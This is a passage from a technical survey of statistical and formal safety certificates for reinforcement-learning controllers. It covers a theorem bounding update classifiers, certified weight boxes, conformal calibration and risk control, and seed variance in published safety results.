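A classifier accepts an update if the update's features fall in some region A. Let P⁻ be the distribution of unsafe updates and P⁺ the distribution of safe ones. The false-acceptance rate is δ = P⁻(A), and the true-acceptance rate, the probability of accepting a safe update, is t = P⁺(A). Scrivens asks whether a sequence of classifiers can satisfy two conditions:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite

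The first condition limits the total risk over an endless series of updates. The second requires the classifiers to accept safe updates often enough that the expected number accepted grows without limit.

The theorem assumes that unsafe updates can occur wherever safe ones can. Let w(x) be the density of safe updates at x divided by the density of unsafe ones. The true-acceptance rate is then an average over unsafe updates, in which each accepted update counts as w(x) and each rejected one as zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of such a product:

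t ≤ √(E⁻[w²]) · √δ

Here E⁻ is the average over unsafe updates. For example, suppose the two distributions are normal, with the same width and centres one standard deviation apart. The first factor is then 1.65, so a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 allows a true-acceptance rate of at most 1.65%. (The best possible classifier achieves only 0.33%.)

Hölder's inequality generalises this to any α > 1 for which the average of w^α is finite:

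t ≤ C · δ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α and C = (E⁻[w^α])^(1/α)

Suppose that the false-acceptance rate at update n is at most c/nᵖ, with p > 1. The true-acceptance rate is then at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). These bounds have a finite sum if pβ > 1, which requires α > p/(p − 1). If the average of w^α is finite for such an α, no sequence of classifiers with this risk schedule can meet both conditions.

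For the two normal distributions, if the false-acceptance rate at step n is 0.01/n², the rates add up to about 0.016 over all steps. With α = 4, the true-acceptance rates add up to less than 0.4, so even if every step offered a safe update, the classifiers would be expected to accept less than one in total.

The theorem does not cover every schedule with a finite total risk. If the false-acceptance rate shrinks in proportion to 1/(n(ln n)²), its sum is finite, but the best classifiers for the two normal distributions can meet both conditions. Scrivens gives a separate limit for a finite number of updates. With 1,000 safe updates and false-acceptance rates that add up to 1, the best classifier can accept about 18 of the safe updates on average. At the much smaller separation measured on Reacher, 0.091 standard deviations, it can accept about 1.4.

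### Why the distance check escapes the theorem

The ball is also a region A. If the check is sound, the ball contains no unsafe updates, so δ = 0. It contains safe updates, so t is greater than zero as long as the proposals sometimes fall inside it. The theorem would require t = 0, but it does not apply here because it assumes that unsafe updates can occur wherever safe ones can, which is false inside the ball.

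The assumption also fails for any classifier that takes all the weights as input. The safety test in these simulations is deterministic, so a given set of weights is always safe or always unsafe. The two distributions therefore do not overlap, and the theorem does not limit such a classifier. It can apply to a classifier that receives only a summary of the weights, such as the 13 features used in some of the experiments, because a safe and an unsafe network can share the same summary. Scrivens lists perfectly separable distributions as an exception to the theorem, but still presents the failures of classifiers that received all 240 weights as confirmation of it.

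The experiments do show that these classifiers learned very little. Scrivens tested 18 configurations on the point robot, and none met the two conditions. A deep network fitted its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but its false-acceptance rates still added up to 52, compared with 66 for its true-acceptance rates. On Reacher, one classifier's false-acceptance rates added up to 57 and its true-acceptance rates to 54, so it was slightly more likely to accept an unsafe update than a safe one.

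Such failures can be explained without a new theorem. Most of the classifiers kept the same threshold throughout, and a constant, nonzero error rate adds up without limit as updates continue. Better features, more examples or a stricter threshold could improve the results.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a different limit, for programs that propose changes to themselves. If the programs' behaviour is unbounded and proposals can refer to the check, any check that always finishes and never accepts a false improvement must miss infinitely many real ones. The proof does not apply when the check evaluates each program for only a fixed number of steps, as a simulated robot test does.

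### A certified box of weights

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a safe region of weights without estimating a Lipschitz constant. The method is for a policy that has learned one task safely and now has to learn another. It guarantees that the policy remains safe on the original task, but only if there are finitely many states and actions.

The software first lists every state in which at least one action could lead directly to an unsafe state, together with the safe actions there. In each of these states, the policy's most probable action must be safe. If a state has M safe actions, this is guaranteed when their probabilities add up to more than M/(M + 1). With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. At least one of them then has a probability above 25%, while all unsafe actions together have less than 25%.

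The software uses interval bounds to prove this for many policies at once. The bounds described earlier covered a range of inputs to a fixed network, but these cover a range of network weights for a fixed state. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a lower limit on the probability of a safe action.

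An optimiser then searches for the largest box of weights that keeps this limit above the threshold. Each weight has its own permitted range, so insensitive weights can move further than sensitive ones. If a weight leaves its range during training on the new task, the software resets it to the nearest permitted value. Every policy produced during this training is therefore safe on the original task, as long as it always takes its most probable action.

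The main test used Frozen Lake, in which a character must cross a grid without falling into holes. The new task had holes in different places. The table shows the results on a 4-by-4 grid, averaged over ten seeds. EWC, a common method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the original task.

| Method | Original task: listed states with a safe choice | Original task: safe runs | New task: success |
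|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a larger, 8-by-8 grid, the restriction lowered SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task to 88%, while both other methods always succeeded. In a second game, about collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones, all three methods produced only safe runs on the original task. However, the policies from unrestricted training and EWC still favored an unsafe action in about 7% of the listed states, which their runs happened not to reach.

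The guarantee covers every state of the original task, whereas the distance check on the arm relied on ten simulated episodes. The guarantee does not cover the new task, so the character can still fall into the new holes while it learns. The box may also contain no policy that does the new task well.

SafeAdapt builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which computed such regions for models that learn from labelled data. Its method could check a requirement only on a finite sample of inputs, so its guarantee includes a probability of failure. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this by listing all the relevant states, which is impossible for an arm with real-valued joint angles and speeds. They leave continuous control to future work.

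Extending the method to the arm would require bounding the network's output over ranges of weights and states at once, which would make the bounds looser. The proof would also have to cover the arm's motion over many steps. A list of actions that could cause a collision in the next step would not be enough, because by then a moving arm, like the cart, may be unable to stop in time.

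## Certificates estimated from test runs

Samples can bound a failure rate, though they cannot give an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. A failure rate is an average, and a common failure would probably have appeared in the sample. Engineers can therefore certify a policy from test runs alone, without a model of the machine, an invariant set or access to the network's weights, but the certificate applies only to runs like those in the test.

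### A margin from nineteen runs

Conformal calibration can set a safety margin as well as a threshold for blocking actions. The split version sets the margin using data that was not used to train the predictor.

Suppose a formula predicts where the cart will stop, and engineers record 19 runs. Each run's score is the number of centimetres by which the cart overshot the prediction. If the 18th smallest score is 12 centimetres, the engineers can claim that the next run has at most a 10% chance of overshooting by more than 12 centimetres.

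As before, the proof assumes only that the runs are interchangeable (technically, "exchangeable"), so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the other scores only if it ranks 19th or 20th, with probability 2/20. For n runs and an error probability α, the margin is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 10% and fewer than nine runs, this rank is higher than n, so no finite margin supports the claim.

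*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses a score that covers a whole run, to bound the errors in a robot's estimate of its own state at all sampling times at once. Engineers must be able to measure the true state during calibration to compute these errors.

### When some failures are worse than others

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from yes-or-no failures to any loss with a known maximum B. For the cart, the loss could be the share of a run that it spends too close to the wall, so B is 1. To keep the expected loss at or below α, engineers choose the smallest margin λ for which

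(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in run i with margin λ, and B stands in for the unknown loss of the next run. Suppose the losses of the 19 runs add up to 1.3 with a margin of 20 centimetres and to 0.8 with 30 centimetres. The left side is then 0.115 with the smaller margin and 0.09 with the larger, so only the larger margin meets a limit of 0.1. The smaller one fails even though its average loss in the test runs is 0.068.

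If the engineers also knew the new run's loss, they could pick the smallest margin at which the 20 losses average at most 0.1. Each of the 20 runs is equally likely to be the new one, so the new run's expected loss at that margin would be at most 0.1. Using B instead of the real loss can only make the margin larger, and a larger margin never increases the loss, so the bound still holds. If every loss is 0 or 1, the formula allows one failure in 19 runs, as the rank rule does.

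The argument fails if a larger margin can increase the loss, for example by making the cart brake early so that another vehicle hits it from behind. *Conformal Risk Control* gives examples in which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) replaces each loss at margin λ with the highest loss at λ or any larger margin. This restores the guarantee but can make the chosen margin much larger.

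### What the percentage averages over

The 10% in the first example is a marginal guarantee, which means it averages over both the calibration data and the new run. The margin from any one set of 19 runs may therefore have a higher error probability. If ties between scores are impossible, this probability has a 42% chance of exceeding 10% and an 8% chance of exceeding 20%. With 999 calibration runs, it would almost always be between 8% and 12%.

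*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) uses the term "calibration-conditional" for a certificate that states the risk of unlucky calibration data separately. If engineers use the largest of 29 scores as their margin, the marginal error probability is at most 1/30, or 3.3%. The calibration-conditional certificate for the same margin states with 95% confidence that the error probability is at most 10%.

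*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) converts k failures in N test runs into a marginal error level of (k + 1)/(N + 1), which is 1% for no failures in 99 runs. This figure can mislead, because a policy that fails in 2% of runs has a 13.5% chance of getting through 99 runs without a failure. The paper also gives the distribution of the true failure probability for a fixed calibration set, which accounts for this chance variation.

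Neither kind of certificate holds for every individual state, because the average can hide states from which every run fails. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. An exact state almost never recurs, so estimating its failure rate from test runs requires further assumptions, such as that the failure rate varies smoothly between states. If engineers can recognise a dangerous condition in advance, such as oil on the floor, they can calibrate for it separately, given enough test runs under that condition.

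As with conformal reachability, the policy and the mix of conditions must be the same in calibration and operation. Adding the safety margin can break this requirement. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a paper on power grid frequency control, used a controller without the margin in its calibration runs, although the final controller includes it.

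### Certifying the data a policy learns from

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from recorded runs without operating the machine. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify a selection of such runs and then train a policy to imitate the selected runs. A run is unsafe if its total cost, such as the time spent in hazard zones, exceeds a set limit.

A network first learns from comparisons of short clips which behaviour is safer, and scores every recorded run. The software then draws 200 runs at random and obtains a safe or unsafe label for each. The aim is to show, with an error probability of at most 10%, that no more than 25% of the selected runs are unsafe.

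The first candidate selection is the top 15% of runs by score, which contains about 30 of the labelled runs. If just over a quarter of this selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among the 30 would be slightly below 10%, so four or fewer is enough for a certificate. The software then tries larger selections in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fails. Repeated testing does not raise the error probability, because a false certificate can occur only if the first selection that is really too unsafe passes its test.

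To check the guarantee, Haroon and Fleming kept the scores fixed and drew new calibration samples 2,000 times for each combination of 14 tasks, three trained scorers and four sample sizes. The highest rate of false certificates was 7.8% of all draws, below the guaranteed limit of 10%. The table shows some of the results with 200 labels, averaged over the scorers.

| Task | Draws with a certificate | Draws with a false certificate | False share of certificates |
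|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The theorem limits the share of draws that produce a false certificate (third column), but an engineer who holds a certificate needs to know the share of certificates that are false (fourth column). On PointGoal2 and Ant, even the best selection contains too many unsafe runs, so only a lucky sample can produce a certificate, and every certificate is false. The share of certificates that are false is at most 10% divided by the share of draws that produce a certificate, which gives a limit of 15% for PointGoal1 and no useful limit for PointGoal2.

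An engineer with a single sample doesn't know how often other samples would have produced a certificate. Haroon and Fleming estimate this rate from the same 200 labels and use it to bound the share of certificates that are false. The bound was correct in all 24 combinations of task and scorer that produced a certificate in at least a tenth of samples, but in only one of the other 16.

A certificate for the training data does not cover the trained policy, which may imitate that data badly. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the trained policies had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Conversely, the policies' average cost was within budget on 12 of the 15 main tasks, although the software issued certificates on only four.

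Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies. They ran each policy 100 times, pooled the results over all tasks and training seeds, and concluded with 90% confidence that at most 22.4% of runs exceed the budget. For policies that imitated all the recorded runs, the upper bound was 62.7%. With 2,000 new runs per policy, they could certify that the *average* cost was within budget for every training seed on ten tasks. These tests require running the policy, which the offline setting may not allow.

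### Deciding whether to deploy

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) certify decisions about whole policies. Their software approves a policy for use, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. They tested it on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant.

A "deployment contract" specifies how often the plant will meet each combination of conditions, such as sensor noise and delay. A policy fails under given conditions if its performance score is below 0.8, and it is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions drawn from the contract.

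Testing on a regular grid wastes simulations on conditions in which the policy obviously works or obviously fails. Jang and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far and choose the next conditions x by maximising

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The first term favours conditions whose predicted score μ is close to the boundary between success and failure. The second favours those where the prediction has a large standard deviation σ. In the third, w is high for conditions that are common under the contract. The constants β and γ set the relative weights.

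A neural network turns the results of this search into a predicted risk p for the policy. The search oversamples difficult conditions, so its results cannot be used for calibration. Jang and colleagues therefore label 500 other policies as safe or unsafe using new conditions drawn from the contract. Each safe policy gets a score of 0, and each unsafe policy gets a score of 1 − p, which is large if the network underestimated the risk. The margin q is the 451st smallest score, and the software approves a new policy only if p + q is at most 0.05.

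If it approves an unsafe policy, then p is at most 0.05 − q, so the policy's score is at least 0.95 + q. This is greater than q, which happens with probability at most 10%. Therefore

Pr(approved and unsafe) ≤ 0.10

The rule can approve a policy only if q is at most 0.05. At least 451 of the 500 calibration policies must therefore be safe, or be unsafe with a predicted risk of at least 0.95. If fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, approving every policy would also satisfy the bound, so the bound alone does not show that the software can distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones.

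The experiments provide better evidence of that. They report the share of approved policies that are unsafe, which is a stricter measure than the one in the theorem. A definite decision is any result other than abstaining.

| Method | Unsafe share of approved policies | Definite decisions | Simulated runs in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a fixed rule | 13.0% | 77.0% | 400 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 280 |
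| Ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% | 320 |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 152 |

A figure caption in the paper gives 8.6% for grid or random sampling, which conflicts with the 13.0% in its main results. Random sampling needed more than 300 simulated runs to bring the unsafe share down to 5%, about twice as many as the boundary search. Most of this reduction in runs comes from searching near the boundary, since an existing method that does so without considering the contract needed 185 runs. When Jang and colleagues replaced the active search in their method, the unsafe share rose to 12.0%, and when they removed the option to abstain, it rose to 16.4%.

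The guarantee assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. An engineer who trains many policies and submits the one with the highest reward violates this assumption. The guarantee also requires the contract to match real operation. The unsafe share rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

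### Safe because nothing happened

A certificate also depends on which runs count as successes. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) evaluated three trained controllers on a simulated task from the Safety-Gymnasium collection, in which a simple robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The software adds random noise to the controller's action and executes the first noisy proposal that passes a check. They tested each controller with one and with four proposals per step, giving six combinations.

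Each combination ran once from each of 256 fixed starting positions. A run succeeded if it had no violation before reaching the goal or before 500 steps had passed, whichever came first. Khilji and colleagues computed a lower limit on the success probability with Hoeffding's inequality:

successes/256 − √(ln(6/0.001) / (2 · 256))

The square root is 0.13. The six limits hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. The combinations had between 187 and 211 successes, so the lowest limit is 60%. Randomized smoothing extends the result to small shifts in the centre of the noise. For any sequence of shifts with a total size of at most 0.02, the limits range from 56% to 66%, so all six exceed Khilji and colleagues' target of 50%.

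However, only 59 to 107 of the 256 runs in each combination reached the goal. Another 98 to 133 counted as successes but timed out. A robot that stayed at a starting position clear of hazards would probably have earned a better certificate than any of these controllers. The same formula gives a lower limit of at most 29% on the probability of reaching the goal without a violation, across all combinations.

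Khilji and colleagues state that the certificate does not cover task completion. They report that an earlier study, which required the robot to reach the goal, did not certify a 50% success rate. They chose the new definition of success after a pilot with 16 other starting positions and fixed it before the final test, so the statistics are valid for that definition. The limits are averages over the 256 starting positions and do not apply to other positions or to any single one.

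### When the policy changes the data

Conformal certificates assume a fixed policy, but engineers often want to use old data to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this problem. They start with a policy π₀ whose risk is known to be acceptable and an improved but untested policy π. Their combined policy chooses action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

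min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x))

A small cap β gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the cart can drive carefully, with no risk, or fast, with a 30% risk of a violation. The old policy drives fast 10% of the time, so its risk is 3%. The new policy drives fast 80% of the time, so its risk is 24%. With β = 1, the combined policy's probabilities before rescaling are 0.1 for driving fast and 0.2 for driving carefully. After rescaling, it drives fast a third of the time and has a risk of 10%.

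The engineers can estimate this risk without trying the combined policy. Under that policy, the cart would drive fast 3.3 times as often as under the old one, so they count each recorded fast trip 3.3 times and each careful trip 0.74 times. They don't need a model of the cart, because only the policy has changed and they know the action probabilities for both policies.

Estimating the risk for many caps and picking the largest that looks safe would introduce a bias, because the choice favours caps whose risk the data happen to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues start with the smallest cap, raise it step by step and stop before the first value that fails the test. The test adds a worst-case loss for the next action, as in conformal risk control. They prove that

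expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration point is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%, so the promised risk can be noticeably higher than the target. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of updates, so the experiments use approximations.

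Those experiments cover medical question answering, the selection of training data and the design of artificial sequences that mimic biological molecules. In the sequence task, more than 80% of proposals became infeasible without the cap, while the method kept the rate under control. None of the tasks involves controlling a machine over many steps, where each action changes the states that follow. In such control tasks, the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at every step. If each action is only 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, a 100-step run gets a weight of almost 14,000, so a few recorded runs can dominate the estimate. Policies that always choose a single action in a given state, such as those trained with TD3, have no such likelihood ratios.

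*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) avoids these ratios by adding an allowance to the conformal margin. If an update can raise any run's score by at most 3 centimetres, a 12-centimetre margin becomes 15 centimetres. The engineers must then bound how strongly a change in the policy affects a run, which the distance check on the robot arm could only estimate.

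## How results vary across random seeds

A certificate from test runs covers one trained policy, and repeating the training with a different random seed produces another. Chance affects a published safety result in three places:

- The training seed affects which policy comes out of training.
- The calibration sample determines a threshold or margin. Haroon and Fleming isolated its effect by drawing 2,000 new samples while keeping the scores fixed.
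- The test runs, with their random starting states and disturbances, determine how many failures the engineers see.

An engineer who wants to use one particular policy needs many test runs of that policy, and results from other seeds don't matter. But a claim that a training *method* produces safe policies covers every policy the method might produce, so each seed counts as one observation. The same is true of claims about safety during training.

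With a sound filter, safety should not depend on the seed, but the reward and the number of interventions still can. Without a filter, the seed can also affect whether a verifier succeeds and how large a region it can verify.

### Two groups of five

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Readers would have concluded that one algorithm was better if the two groups had been labelled as different algorithms.

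One example does not show how often this error occurs, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the groups differ more in some splits than in others. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured its frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?* by repeatedly drawing two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and testing for a difference. A test at the 5% level should report a false difference in 5% of cases. With five seeds per group, a bootstrap test, which resamples the data, did so in about 10%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, came closer to 5% but still exceeded it.

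Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. Welch's test divides the difference between the two means by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds, and N is the number of seeds per algorithm. In another experiment, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm with five seeds each. The mean rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (t ≈ 1.9). If the true difference is as large as the observed one, the test misses it 51% of the time with five seeds per variant and 19% of the time with ten. When they used ten seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

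Calculating how many seeds to run requires an estimate of the standard deviation, and an estimate from five seeds is often too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, underestimating it by 40% reduces the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They therefore advise using at least 20 seeds for the estimate and then running more seeds than the calculation requires.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and examined the results from smaller samples of these runs. The median score was still quite uncertain with 50 runs. They recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and replacing the mean or median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. When they applied their methods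 to published results on six continuous-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat.

### Counting safe seeds

A comparison of rewards concerns averages, but a safety claim also depends on how many seeds produce an unsafe policy. Suppose a share p of all seeds do. The probability that n seeds in a row are safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

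p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds tested, all safe | Share of future seeds that could still be unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Scrivens reported that one of five seeds failed for the robot arm, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the share of seeds that fail. The method might almost always work, or it might fail in most training runs. With one failure, it takes 93 seeds to bring the upper bound on that share below 5%, compared with 59 if none fail.

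Comparing two methods this way is just as hard. If one method is safe in all five of its seeds, the other must be unsafe in at least four of its five for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such counts.

Testing each policy more often does not solve the problem. Suppose engineers train n policies and test each of them m times. The standard error of the measured failure rate is

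√(B²/n + W²/(nm))

where B is the standard deviation of the true failure rates between seeds and W is the standard deviation between runs of the same policy. More runs per policy shrink only the second term. For example, let the average failure rate be 20%, with B at 10 percentage points and W at about 39. Five seeds with 50 runs each give a standard error of 5.1 points. Increasing the number of runs per seed to 1,000 lowers it only to 4.5. Twenty seeds with 50 runs each give 2.5 points, with a fifth as many test runs in total.

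The policy trained from each seed has to be tested over multiple runs before it can be counted as safe. A policy that fails in 0.1% of runs has about a 90% chance of passing 100 test runs, so a claim of "ten safe seeds" means little without the number of test runs per seed.

### What an average hides

In the quadrotor study by Yun and colleagues, the seed could greatly affect safety without a filter, but a filter removed this effect. They compared eight methods on the quadrotor and on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane. In both tasks, the target path left the safe set, so any policy that followed it exactly would commit a violation. They trained each method with ten seeds and ran 1,000 tests per seed.

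The table shows five of the methods. The safety columns give the percentage of safe runs over all 10,000 runs, the interquartile mean of that percentage across the ten seeds, and the percentage for the worst seed. The error is the mean position error in metres (sideways only, for the vehicle), with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: error | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: error |
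|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 100; 100; 100 | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 100; 100; 100 | 0.53 ± 0.01 |
| Older recovery filter (MPS) | 100; 100; 100 | 2.00 ± 0.08 | 97.8; 97.8; 96.8 | 0.67 ± 0.16 |
| Large penalty, no filter | 99.9; 100; 99.8 | 1.25 ± 0.33 | 100; 100; 100 | 1.13 ± 0.23 |
| SAC with a cost limit | 58.6; 64.3; 0 | 2.14 ± 0.70 | 30.0; 16.7; 0 | 0.54 ± 0.18 |
| CPO | 70.0; 83.3; 0 | 10.28 ± 4.36 | 64.2; 73.7; 0 | 4.83 ± 6.25 |

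For CPO on the quadrotor, the interquartile mean is 83.3%, 70% of all runs were safe, and the worst seed was never safe. These figures are exactly what would result if seven seeds were safe in every run and three in none. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of the ten results would then leave one seed at 0% and five at 100%, which average 83.3%. In that case, testing one seed 1,000 times would reveal no more about the others than testing it once.

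Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean for comparing performance without letting a few extreme runs decide the result. In a safety study, the extreme runs may be the most important ones. With ten seeds, two can be completely unsafe without lowering the interquartile mean. An ordinary mean includes them, but it can't distinguish a method that fails in 30% of episodes with every seed from one that always fails with three seeds in ten.

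On the vehicle task, neither the large penalty nor the filter with a learned backup had any safety violations, but only the filter has a proof of safety. The evidence for the penalty is ten safe seeds, which is consistent with up to 26% of future seeds being unsafe. Yun and colleagues report an interval of 100% to 100% for the penalty because resampling ten identical results always gives the same result. On the quadrotor, the same penalty method had violations in at least one seed.

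The filter, rather than the learned policy, provided the safety. When Yun and colleagues switched the filter off for the quadrotor policy with the smallest tracking error, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test runs. The older filter's failures on the vehicle task had little to do with the training seed, since even its worst seed was safe in 96.8% of runs. Yun and colleagues attribute these failures to rapid switching at the lane boundary.

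The ten seeds did not cover every source of variation in training. In a further quadrotor test with two added walls, all ten policies shared one learned backup controller, so the results do not show how much the permitted region would change if that controller were retrained. In the main study, Yun and colleagues chose one saved version of each policy based on ten trial runs. The results therefore apply to training followed by this selection, and the last policy of a training run might do worse.

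*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports both the mean and the share of seeds that meet the safety requirement. Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained each method with 30 seeds, required that at most 2% of runs exceed a cost limit, and measured the violation rate over the second half of training. The tasks include EcoAnt, a four-legged robot with a limited battery; PointGoal, a navigation task with hazards; and IcyLake, a small grid world. The methods include their own, Canary, and two existing ones, CPPO and CVaR-CPO, which limit the average cost of the worst runs.

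| Task | Method | Mean violation rate | Seeds within the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% |

On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO's mean is at the limit, but almost half of its seeds exceed it. On PointGoal, CPPO's mean is more than twice the limit, yet almost half of its seeds stay within it. Canary's published standard error on IcyLake is 0.7 percentage points. With 30 seeds and a mean of 1.6%, that is possible only if at least one seed had a violation rate of about 9% or more. Canary's safety also reduced its reward, which was 4 on PointGoal, compared with 69 for a learner that ignored the safety constraint.

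### When the same seed gives a different result

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether a model that compares images with text descriptions could help a simulated car learn to avoid collisions. They counted a run as a catastrophe if its total cost was more than four times the budget. In the hardest setting, with ten seeds and 50 test runs per seed, the model's signals lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%.

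Resampling whole seeds gave a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points for the reduction. Treating all 500 runs per method as independent would have given an interval of about 6.9 to 17.5 points, making the result look much more precise than it is.

They also trained a second set of policies with the same configuration. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 points in the easy setting, 6.8 in the medium one and 8.2 in the hard one. For the four seeds that both sets used in the hard setting, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the reported improvement. Using the same seed therefore did not reproduce the result. Agarwal and colleagues note that a fixed seed may not control every source of randomness, because calculations on graphics processors can vary between runs. Even a perfectly repeatable result would not show how a method performs with other seeds.

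In the easy setting, which had only three seeds, the signals raised the catastrophe rate from 14.0% to 32.7%. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which evaluated a method of the same name in the same simulator, found no consistent benefit in the hard setting, where typical rewards were similar with and without the signals but a few seeds did catastrophically badly with them. Differences in the evaluation may explain part of the disagreement, but the hard-setting improvement needs another replication before engineers rely on it.

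### Seeds and verification

The seed can affect what can be proved about a network much more than it affects the network's ordinary performance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested each on 100 images, trying to prove that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, while the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some proofs may be missing because the verifier was limited to five minutes per image, so a low share does not necessarily mean that a network is fragile. The figures may also differ for control policies.

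Le and Cao call it unsound to train many networks and keep the one with the most proofs. They are right if the researcher then presents the result as typical of the training method, or expects the same share of proofs on new images. On a second dataset, which shows frost on Mars, the correlation between the networks' results on two halves of the test images was as low as 31%. But a proof for a whole region of states holds for the chosen policy no matter how many others failed, so an engineer may keep training policies until one passes.

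Choosing a policy for its clean test record undermines a safety certificate based on those same runs. If 20 policies each fail in 2% of runs, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them passes 100 test runs without a failure. Engineers therefore have to test the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

Even without such selection, verification can fail for a policy that never failed in testing, as it did for Corsi and colleagues and for Kresse and colleagues. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a trained controller had no crashes from 1,000 starting conditions. Verification took 1.9 hours and still found 11,059 regions containing counterexamples to the controller's specification, though not every counterexample necessarily leads to a crash.

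### What a report should contain

Many papers still report only averages over a few seeds. *CAPSULE* (2026), for example, reports the mean and variance of safety violations over five seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten seeds for most of the experiments in *CRAX* because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean follows the same pattern, extending 9 standard deviations to either side with two seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Ten seeds may therefore be enough to compare mean rewards, but they are too few to show that unsafe seeds are rare. The *CRAX* simulator trains policies up to 200 times as fast as comparable older benchmarks, which makes 59 seeds a more realistic goal for simulated tasks.

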